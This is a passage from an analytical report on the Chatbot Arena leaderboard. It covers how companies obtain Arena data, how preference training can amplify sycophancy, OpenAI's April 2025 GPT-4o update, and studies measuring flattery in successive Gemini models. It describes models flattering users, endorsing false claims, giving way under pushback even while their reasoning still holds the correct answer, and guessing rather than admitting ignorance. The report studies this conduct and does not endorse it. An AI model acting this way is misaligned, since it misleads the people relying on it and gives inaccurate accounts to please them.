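Karpathy's experience and the Arena's rankings could also both be accurate if people want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics), Gârbacea, Wang and Tan tried to measure how much voters differ. They used a public set of Arena votes from 2023 and selected the 115 of its 13,383 users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models separately for each user and calculated how well each ranking correlated with the one from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

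| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

Gârbacea and colleagues have too little data per user to support their conclusion that one overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. The average user entered about 59 prompts across 20 models, so each model had about six battles per user. A score based on six battles has a standard error of roughly 140 points.

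Suppose all 115 users had the same taste, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points. One user's scores would then correlate with the true ones at about 100/√(100² + 142²), or 0.58. For a user with 30 prompts, the correlation would be 0.45. The average of 0.43 under Elo is close to what noise alone could produce.

The Bradley–Terry result is stranger, because it comes from the same votes. The method is probably unreliable with so few votes from each user. A model that wins all three or four of its battles with a user gets, in principle, an infinite score, whereas Elo starts every model at the same score and moves it by at most 32 points per battle. Gârbacea and colleagues instead think Bradley–Terry picks up individual taste better than Elo does.

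They also found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict which models that user preferred. For Elo scores, the prediction error was 35% lower than when they assumed everyone had the average taste. This is better evidence of real differences between users, but they tested the prediction model on only 18 people and chose its design using the same 18, which tends to make the result look too good.

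The votes are too old to show whether people disagreed about Gemini's experimental releases. But a programmer who prefers Claude and a crowd that prefers Gemini can both be right about what suits them, and more votes from the crowd would not settle which model the programmer should use.

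## How Arena data and preference training can shape a model

A company that wants to please Arena voters can release the version they liked best, and it can also train its next model on what people ask on the site and how they vote. Google has received a great deal of Arena data but hasn't said whether it used any of it to train Gemini.

### What a company receives

Prompts and votes reach a company by different routes. If the company runs its own model, the Arena has to send each prompt to the company's servers to get an answer, so the company can record everything people ask that model. People vote later, on the Arena's own page, and the company learns of a vote only if the Arena passes it on.

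LMSYS (2024) shared up to 20% of the votes from private tests and let companies request early access to battles involving their models, though it might hide the opponent's name. It withheld the rest of the data because of the risk of overfitting, which here means learning to do well on one test without becoming more useful in general.

In a post for its second anniversary, LMArena (2025) wrote that it gave 20% of its data to companies to help them improve their models "from our community's perspective". By then it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. In the policy it published in April 2026, Arena doesn't mention the 20% limit and says only that it shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help companies improve their models.

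A company that runs its models on its own servers can collect far more Arena data than the Arena shares with it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the Arena sent Cohere's models 567,319 requests between November 2024 and April 2025. The Arena shared 43,729 battles from a full year with Cohere. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may get only the shared battles.

Prompts are useful even without votes, because a company can have its own staff or a reward model judge the answers. Votes are much less useful without the text, because a reward model can't learn what people liked about model A's answer from a record that A beat model B. Since July 2025, LMArena has promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking, but the text of only some conversations.

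### Google's share

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. They had no access to Google's records and instead added up the battles for each company's models, using the Arena's published statistics for 243 models. The site had collected about 3 million votes, and each battle sends a prompt to two models, for a total of about 6 million requests. Google's share would be roughly 1.2 million.

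Two models answer every prompt, so two companies can receive the same prompt. The study's shares for proprietary, open-weight and fully open models add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of the places in battles, with two places per prompt. If so, Google saw more than 19.2% of the prompts. If the Arena had paired models at random, a company with 19.2% of the places would have seen about 35% of the prompts. The published statistics also seem to leave out battles with private variants, which would add to Google's total.

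LMArena disputed the study's figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the correct figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The study's two groups of open models together come to 38.6%. In its reply, LMArena did not challenge the study's estimate for Google.

The study's other figure for Google, a maximum daily sampling rate of 34%, is much narrower in scope. A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues calculated the 34% from battles their script started, and it describes a single private variant, enigma, which appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025. With so few battles, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 27% to 42%. The 34% is also the highest of many daily figures, so chance probably inflated it.

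| Model | Date in 2025 | Battles in the sample | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| enigma (Google, private) | 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| phantom (Google, private) | 15 March | 39 of 154 | 25% |
| goblin (Google, private) | 31 January | 36 of 152 | 24% |
| gemini-test (Google, private) | 27 February | 32 of 154 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp-02-05 | 20 February | 12 of 116 | 10% |
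| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 17 January | 12 of 175 | 7% |

Google's highest rates in the sample all came from private variants, and none of its released models went above 11%. Private testing therefore gave Google prompts as well as scores. Cohere's share of prompts similarly rose from 5.9% when it entered one variant to 19.4% when it entered three.

The Arena shows new and leading models more often, which could explain such rates if the variants were strong. This practice isn't evidence that the site set out to help Google, but a company with several strong new models still gets far more data than a company with one weaker model.

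### What old prompts are worth

The Arena relies on people asking new questions to guard against overfitting. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-question conversations from Cohere's servers. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% including near-duplicates.

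A company could gain a little from these repeats alone. If it had already seen 9% of next month's prompts, and preparing for them raised its win rate in those battles from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.8%, worth about 12 points of Arena score. The Arena's limit on often-repeated prompts should reduce the gain.

The general mix of questions is probably more valuable than the repeated ones. Arena users differ from the public, and in early 2025 the site rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A company with recent data can see such a shift and adjust, for example by adding more Russian to its training data. It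 can do this without training on any Arena conversations, by using them only to decide how much of each kind of data to include or to guide the creation of artificial examples.

### An experiment with Arena data

To find out how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, changing only the mix of training data. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each run used about 166,000 examples. Arena battles supplied none of them in the first run, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, other languages, mathematics and code.

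They then tested the three models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. A version of GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
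| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the model went from losing three quarters of its comparisons to matching Llama. The gain was 26 percentage points, which the study describes as a relative gain of 112%. The model made most of that gain with 30% Arena data.

The MMLU scores stayed flat, so the gain didn't carry over to exam questions. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena. But a model learns most of what MMLU asks before fine-tuning begins, so even a better set of chat examples might not raise the score. A test of everyday requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been more informative.

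LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena", because its questions never change and no human judges the answers. Singh and colleagues point out that LMArena itself published Arena-Hard, and that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes.

That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it covers only models that various companies had built in the usual way. A model trained on Arena conversations might learn habits that GPT-4o rewards more than people do, and the two rankings could then disagree. So LMArena is right that nobody should expect the same gain in human votes. Still, it would be surprising if training on Arena conversations helped with Arena prompts under one judge but not at all under another.

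The experiment is even weaker evidence of the size of any gain for Google. Cohere's first model had no Arena data, whereas Google already had human-preference data from some source, and adding more data of the same kind usually helps less than the first batch did.

In discussing whether such training is unfair, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on the test set (the actual questions and answers) from training on the test task. If the aim is to build a chatbot that people like, practising on what people like is legitimate. The unfairness comes from unequal access to the data. Limiting future data would let companies keep what they had already collected, so he proposes that the Arena release all its data to everyone. That would make the ranking fairer between companies, but it would also make it easier for all of them to train for voters' tastes,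 including those that voters might regret.

### What Google has disclosed

According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the post-training data for that family of models consisted of instructions paired with answers, human-preference data, and examples of tool use. The report does not identify the source of the preference data.

Google used supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. It put more computing power into reinforcement learning than it had for Gemini 1.5. It also relied more on "verifiable rewards", where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, and on rewards from AI models that assess an answer. These methods make a model less dependent on human preferences, at least for the tasks they cover.

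Google then cites the Arena as evidence that the changes worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, which means an expected win rate of 67%, and 2.5 Flash scored 111 points above its predecessor. The first figure in Google's report plots each model's Arena score against its price. Google clearly followed the Arena closely and treated a higher score as progress, but a company can do that without training on the site's data.

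Later documents add little detail. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that card. In a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) uses the same general terms.

Stanford researchers asked Google about its training data for their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name its main sources of new human-generated data "for safety and security reasons". It also declined to name the products and services whose usage data it trains on, and it scored zero on both questions. Google did say that its artificial training data comes from earlier and current Gemini models.

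Google says it withholds details about its training data because they help attackers tamper with it. This concern has some merit for the Arena, because if people knew that votes there trained Gemini, someone could vote in bulk for answers that recommend a certain product. But the same secrecy prevents anyone outside Google from learning whether the Arena influenced the model.

These descriptions of Gemini's post-training data neither confirm nor rule out that Google used Arena prompts or votes. LMArena tells its voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained", but names no company. The Google documents contain nothing like the Arena's statement, quoted by Willison, about Meta's tuning of Llama 4 Maverick.

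Google had the Arena data, a reason to use it and the Arena's encouragement. It would be unsurprising if Google had used the data, but this doesn't show that it did. Google could also have ended up with a similar model by paying its own raters, whose tastes may overlap with those of Arena voters.

### How training amplifies a preference

Wherever the preference data comes from, training on it can exaggerate what people like. Developers generally want a model whose answers earn higher rewards but that stays close to the model they started with, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. If training struck the ideal balance, the new model would choose its answers according to this formula:

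π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and π*(y|x) is the probability after training. The reward model's score for the answer is r(x,y). The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a small β allows a large change. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total for all possible answers gives the probabilities.

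Suppose a model is equally likely to give a warm answer or a blunt one. The reward model scores the warm answer 1 higher, and β is 0.5. The warm answer's weight is then exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, compared with 1 for the blunt answer. After training, the model gives the warm answer 88% of the time (7.39/8.39).

In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of voters chose the warm answer, equivalent to a 174-point lead on the Arena. After training, the model gave the warm answer 88% of the time, a stronger preference than the voters had. A smaller β would have raised that share further.

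| β | Share of warm answers after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

Strong enough training can turn a slight preference among voters into a dominant tendency in the model, even if nobody intends it. If 55% of people choose the warm answer, the reward gap is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the model would give the warm answer 88% of the time. In the raw counts, Arena voters favored a positive tone more than 55% of the time.

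The result also depends on how often the original model gave the warm answer. If it did so only 10% of the time, the training in the first example would raise that to 45% rather than 88%. An answer it almost never gave would still be rare after training.

### When the preference is for agreement

Warmth does little harm by itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to a more serious case, in which a user believes something false and the model can either agree or correct them. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model built on people's choices. (They write the formula with β multiplying the reward, so their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They show that the change in how often the model agrees is:

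change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

In this equation, p is the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ among the agreeing answers, m₀ among the correcting ones, and Z among all answers. In the example above, the change is 0.25 × 6.39/4.19, or 0.38, which raises agreement from 50% to 88%.

Training therefore increases sycophancy only if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the original model almost always corrects the user, p is close to zero and sycophancy changes little. Under gentle training, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

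A reward model learns to favour agreement from people's choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The strength of those preferences matters as well as their number. If people picked the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but picked the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the reward model would learn to favour correction on average, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones.

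Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer or reply "Are you sure?" to a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and had the reward models score them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

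The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A company that releases the private variant with the highest Arena score applies the same kind of selection to whole models.

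The results are less negative than the paper's title suggests. The reward models preferred the correction on most of the questions, so training on them should make a model more honest on those questions. Whether training makes the model more or less honest overall depends on the questions and on how strongly training optimizes for the reward.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people may favour answers that match what they already believe. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as always happens on the Arena. Someone who asks a question with a mistake in it probably shares the mistake, while a paid rater reading the same prompt is more likely to notice it. The researchers did not test the conjecture, but it gives a reason to expect more sycophancy from a model trained on Arena votes than from one trained on independent raters' judgments.

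They also propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with two answers, a penalty of 1 would cancel the reward gap and leave agreement at 50%. Such answers are hard to detect reliably because people often imply a belief without stating it.

### Evidence that preferences are not the main cause

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models and found that most of it was there before preference training began. They chose SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) because the developers had released checkpoints from after pretraining on large amounts of text, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training.

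They used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. A set of questions by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has just expressed. ELEPHANT tests whether a model giving personal advice comforts users, avoids clear guidance or accepts their view of a situation too readily. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

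| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
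| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. The average increase across all nine was about 0.3 points. By contrast, the scores for personal advice had risen by 27 to 35 points before preference training started.

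After its preference training, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which don't rely on human preferences. Its score on the Perez questions then rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, one of the largest late increases. Google's growing use of such rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that its models will avoid sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset triggered a pattern of activity inside the models that goes with sycophantic answers. The fine-tuning data and the preference data triggered it to a broadly similar degree. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four datasets that triggered the pattern most strongly were all fine-tuning sets. In the preference data, the preferred answers triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones, which is the bias Shapira and colleagues describe.

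The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues identify a condition under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic, and they find that it holds for a minority of questions. If training raises sycophancy on some questions and lowers it on others, the average can barely change, as happened in the three open models. The papers differ more in emphasis, since Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

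Neither result transfers directly to Gemini. The three open models are very small by Google's standards. Their developers used methods that learn straight from pairs of answers, whereas Google uses separate reward models and extensive reinforcement learning, which may have a stronger effect. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had themselves been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appeared during fine-tuning may have come indirectly from human preferences.

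If a Gemini version flatters its users, the findings make it harder to conclude that it learned to do so from votes, on the Arena or elsewhere. It might equally have learned this from the example answers it imitated earlier in its training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which users' reactions contributed to flattery. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

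OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI considered the buttons generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

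A small change in the weight of such a signal can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The frank answer leads by half a point if the thumbs data has a weight of 0.25, but trails by half a point if the weight is 0.75. At a β of 0.5, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would flatter the user 27% of the time with the lower weight and 73% with the higher one. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

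User feedback was only one possible cause of the sycophancy. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says that the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had an interest in blaming an unforeseen interaction between the changes, but unlike its critics, it had access to the model and the training data.

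The feedback came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer, often in the middle of a personal conversation, while an Arena voter who sees a frank reply next to a flattering one may notice the difference. But both judge answers to their own questions before finding out whether the advice was any good.

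## Whether Gemini became more flattering, and why

OpenAI has explained in some detail how GPT-4o came to flatter its users, but the evidence on Gemini comes mostly from outside tests and users' accounts. This evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 was more flattering than Gemini 2.0, and Gemini 3 less flattering than 2.5. It is much harder to tell whether the Arena contributed to either change.

### Two early tests

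*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet mathematical and medical questions, then disputed their answers. Gemini switched between a right and a wrong answer in 62% of cases, the highest rate of the three. But most of these switches were corrections, which made up 53% of all cases. Gemini gave up a correct answer in only 9% of cases, the lowest rate of the three.

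*FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer test, criticises SycEval for counting both kinds of change as sycophancy, even though a model should drop a wrong answer after a valid objection. Gemini's 9% may look better than it should, though, because a model that starts with more wrong answers has fewer right ones to abandon.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test of personal advice, and compared eight models' answers with answers written by people. On average, the models offered emotional comfort in 76% of cases, while people did so in 22%. The models accepted the user's view of the situation in 90% of cases, while people did so in 60%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models.

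Cheng and colleagues pointed out that SycEval had ranked Gemini most sycophantic. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests used different Gemini models and most of Gemini's high rate in SycEval came from cases where it corrected a wrong answer. Neither result gives much reason to think that the 1.5 models flattered people more than their rivals did.

### The same prompts on three generations

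*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), by an independent researcher, offers the most direct comparison over time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Keough gave 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from the 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 generations. The prompts invited the models to accept faulty logic, approve of unethical acts or praise the user. Gemini 3 Pro then scored each answer from 1 (neutral, or a refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic approval).

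Without any special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for 3.0. Prompts that demanded praise produced the highest scores. In one, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model agreed, called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

| Average score on prompts demanding praise | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
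|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 2.41 | 3.88 | – |
| Flash | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |
| Pro | – | 4.15 | 3.19 |

The averages for whole generations are not quite comparable, because Keough tested no Pro version of 2.0 and the Pro version of 2.5 scored worst of all. Comparing only the Flash models avoids this problem and shows the same rise and fall.

A Gemini model judged itself and other Gemini models, which is an obvious weakness, so Keough had a DeepSeek model rescore some of the answers. In the one batch that covered all three generations, DeepSeek's scores were about half a point lower for each, so the Gemini judge doesn't seem to have favoured its own generation.

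The check against human opinion is much weaker. The five raters included Keough and three family members, and their sycophancy scores for 73 answers correlated only 0.23 with the judge's. The prompts were also designed to provoke flattery, so the scores don't measure how often Gemini flattered people in ordinary use. Still, a rise of nearly a point in Flash and almost a point and a half in Flash-Lite is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

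### What users noticed in 2.5 Pro

Keough began collecting answers months after the last preview of 2.5 Pro, and none of the tests described here compares the March, May and June versions of that model. The only evidence of how flattering those versions were comes from users' impressions.

*Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, estimated that at least one in every two or three exchanges contained unnecessary praise. It described the problem as "extremely severe" in both AI Studio and the Arena, and reported that requests to stop and standing instructions to be neutral had almost no effect.

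One user, who reached Gemini through another company's service, had liked the preview because it praised less than Claude did, but found that the finished version praised constantly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the June version, and several people called it more sycophantic than the previous one. The essayist Gwern thought the May version had also become more sycophantic, in exchange for being a little better at coding. Others noticed hardly any difference.

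Such reports don't reliably show how common the problem was. People who enjoy praise rarely complain about it, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o that April had made people more alert to flattery. Keough's high score for 2.5 Pro supports the users' claim that the finished model flattered them, but there is no evidence beyond their own reports that the March version was better.

### Mowshowitz's argument about the Arena

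In June 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that he thought Google was optimising for benchmarks, and for things that resemble them, during post-training, and that this made the model less pleasant to use. He was confident that Google was not cheating on benchmarks or lying about its results.

He was troubled that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 included a chart of Arena scores. This suggested to him that Google had reached the top "by caring about Arena", and he took a clear lead there as a hint that a model would probably be sycophantic. He argued that if a company asks people to judge a chatbot's personality, it will end up with a flattering and uncreative one because judges reward that.

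Consistent with this account, the June version gained 24 points on the Arena but fell from fourth place to below at least six other models on LiveBench, a set of tests with fixed answers. However, it did better on several other tests, so Google had not simply sacrificed ability to win votes.

The rest of the argument is inferred from the model's behavior. Google's own raters could have rewarded the same flattery, and Mowshowitz's broader point about judges of personality applies to them as much as to Arena voters.

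### Google's promises for Gemini 3

Google seems to have taken the complaints seriously. In its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it promised answers "trading cliché and flattery for genuine insight". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had worked hard to make the model tell users what they need to hear. Anca Dragan, who co-leads post-training there with a focus on safety and alignment, said her favourite thing about Gemini 3 was that it did this "instead of just cheering me on".

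Google also listed "reduced sycophancy" among Gemini 3's safety improvements, in a passage quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), a page of online research notes. As independent support, the notes cite a study in which Gemini 1.5 was the least sycophantic of 11 models, but that result can't confirm a claim about Gemini 3. Keough's scores are better evidence for Google's claim, since they fell by about a point from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 in both the Flash and Pro lines.

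Mowshowitz was not persuaded. In November 2025 he praised Gemini 3 Pro's intelligence but said it had "no spine" and would flatter the user or reverse itself. In his view, the model was so focused on its training objectives that it gave the answer it predicted people would want, even if that answer was untrue or didn't address the question they had asked.

Early users disagreed about this. One who was using the model to understand his son's cancer treatment said it was not afraid to tell him he was wrong, and another called it terse and direct. Karpathy, who had early access, couldn't at first get it to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of faking them with AI, and it accepted the date only after he turned on web search.

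### The 88% hallucination rate

Mowshowitz also pointed to Gemini 3 Pro's result on AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered a record 53% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was 88%.

The model failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly, and the 88% hallucination rate is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It was therefore wrong on about 41% of all questions and declined about 6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 51%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%.

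Training that rewards guessing is a simpler explanation than sycophancy for a model that never admits ignorance. The habit is related to sycophancy, because a confident answer is more satisfying than "I don't know", but the AA-Omniscience questions stated no belief for the model to agree with. If training gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and a refusal is worth zero, so the model learns to guess every time. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score there only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

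Arena voters could teach the same habit if they prefer a confident guess to an honest refusal. The 88% therefore doesn't show whether the cause is the Arena or tests with checkable answers.

### Gemini 3 beside its rivals

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 compared newer Gemini models with other companies' models, and Gemini did well in one and badly in the other two.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Klem and Peters checked whether each chatbot comforted the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of events. They also told 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted how often a chatbot absolved whichever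 side was asking. They ran both tests through the companies' consumer apps and again through their APIs.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had ten models respond to 20 real conflicts at work or in private life. The same models then rated all the responses for sycophancy.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a model would resist a mistaken user who kept arguing. Another language model played the user for up to 25 turns. The model under test failed if it ended up asserting the user's false claim, or a stereotype, as true.

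| Test | Gemini model | Gemini's result | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, in the app (Klem and Peters) | 3 Flash | 57% sycophantic, lowest of four | 61% to 82% |
| Conflicts, through the API (Klem and Peters) | 3 Flash | 47%, second lowest of four | 45% to 68% |
| Work and private conflicts (Yu and Rau) | 3.1 Pro | Above 4.30 out of 7, among the top three of ten | Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest |
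| False claims, 25 turns (Tang and colleagues) | 3.1 Pro | Gave way on 97%, highest of four commercial models | 65% to 92% |
| Stereotypes, 25 turns (Tang and colleagues) | 3.1 Pro | Gave way on 62%, highest of four commercial models | 20% to 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97% includes six questions on which it never stated the correct position. It gave way on 91 of the other 94, which is still 97%. Half of its failures came within the first five turns and nearly all within ten. With 100 questions in each set, the gaps between Gemini and DeepSeek could be chance, but the gaps to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra are too large for that. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four commercial models tested, also judged the conversations. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

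Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the failures they analysed, even though the model's answer had abandoned it.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are different models, which may explain part of the contrast between the studies. The tasks also differ. Someone describing a quarrel wants sympathy, while the simulated user in SPINE wants the model to give in, and a model can be good at resisting one and bad at the other. Mowshowitz's remark about a model with no spine fits the SPINE results well, although he was writing about Gemini 3 Pro.

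None of these studies tested Gemini 4, and the results above don't show how flattering the Arena's current leaders are. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has an entry for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026.

### What Gemini 3's first place implies

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Arena in November 2025 and was less flattering than its predecessor, at least by Keough's measure. So a model can win without being more flattering than the one before it. Comparisons between companies also support this. Yu and Rau found Claude Opus 4.7 less sycophantic than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus ranks higher in the Arena's November 2026 table.

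Flattery could still win some votes. Suppose Gemini 3's greater ability raised its score by 60 points and its plainer tone lowered it by 15. It would still have gained 45 points and taken the lead, but Google could have gained all 60 by keeping the flattery. Flattery is more tempting when only a few points separate the leaders, as in November 2024 and again two years later.

People don't always like flattery, however. Yu and Rau also showed about 1,000 people answers that ranged from critical to gushing. They trusted the chatbot most and thought it most competent when its answers were neutral or mildly supportive, and both ratings fell once the praise became excessive. This weakens the theory that voters always reward flattery, although these people were reading about other people's conflicts, while Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. In personal relationship conflicts, the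 most gushing answers also seemed warmer than merely sycophantic ones.

### Possible causes

Changes to the Gemini app's system prompt, the hidden text that sets a chatbot's tone and rules, can't explain the rise in flattery in Gemini 2.5. Keough used no system prompt when comparing generations and still found the rise. The forum user also saw the flattery outside the app, in AI Studio and on the Arena.

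The app can still increase sycophancy. Klem and Peters found Gemini 3 Flash 10 percentage points more sycophantic in the app than through the API, but couldn't tell which feature of the app was responsible. In a 2026 forum thread, *Gemini Model General Hallucination, Sycophancy, and System Instructions Non-Adherence*, a user reported sycophancy in the web app that another participant failed to reproduce through the API or AI Studio. Instructions can reduce sycophancy. When Keough told the models to put truth above agreement, their average score on prompts demanding praise fell from 3.27 to 1.28.

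Training on checkable answers may also have made Gemini more flattering, even though the program that grades the answers doesn't reward compliments. Two of the open models that Yang and colleagues studied had this training last, and five of their six sycophancy scores rose during it. The average increase was 2.9 points, most of it from a single score. Google relied more on this kind of training for Gemini 2.5 than for 1.5. If it was the main cause, Gemini 3 should have been even more flattering, unless Google cut back on the training or corrected for its effect.

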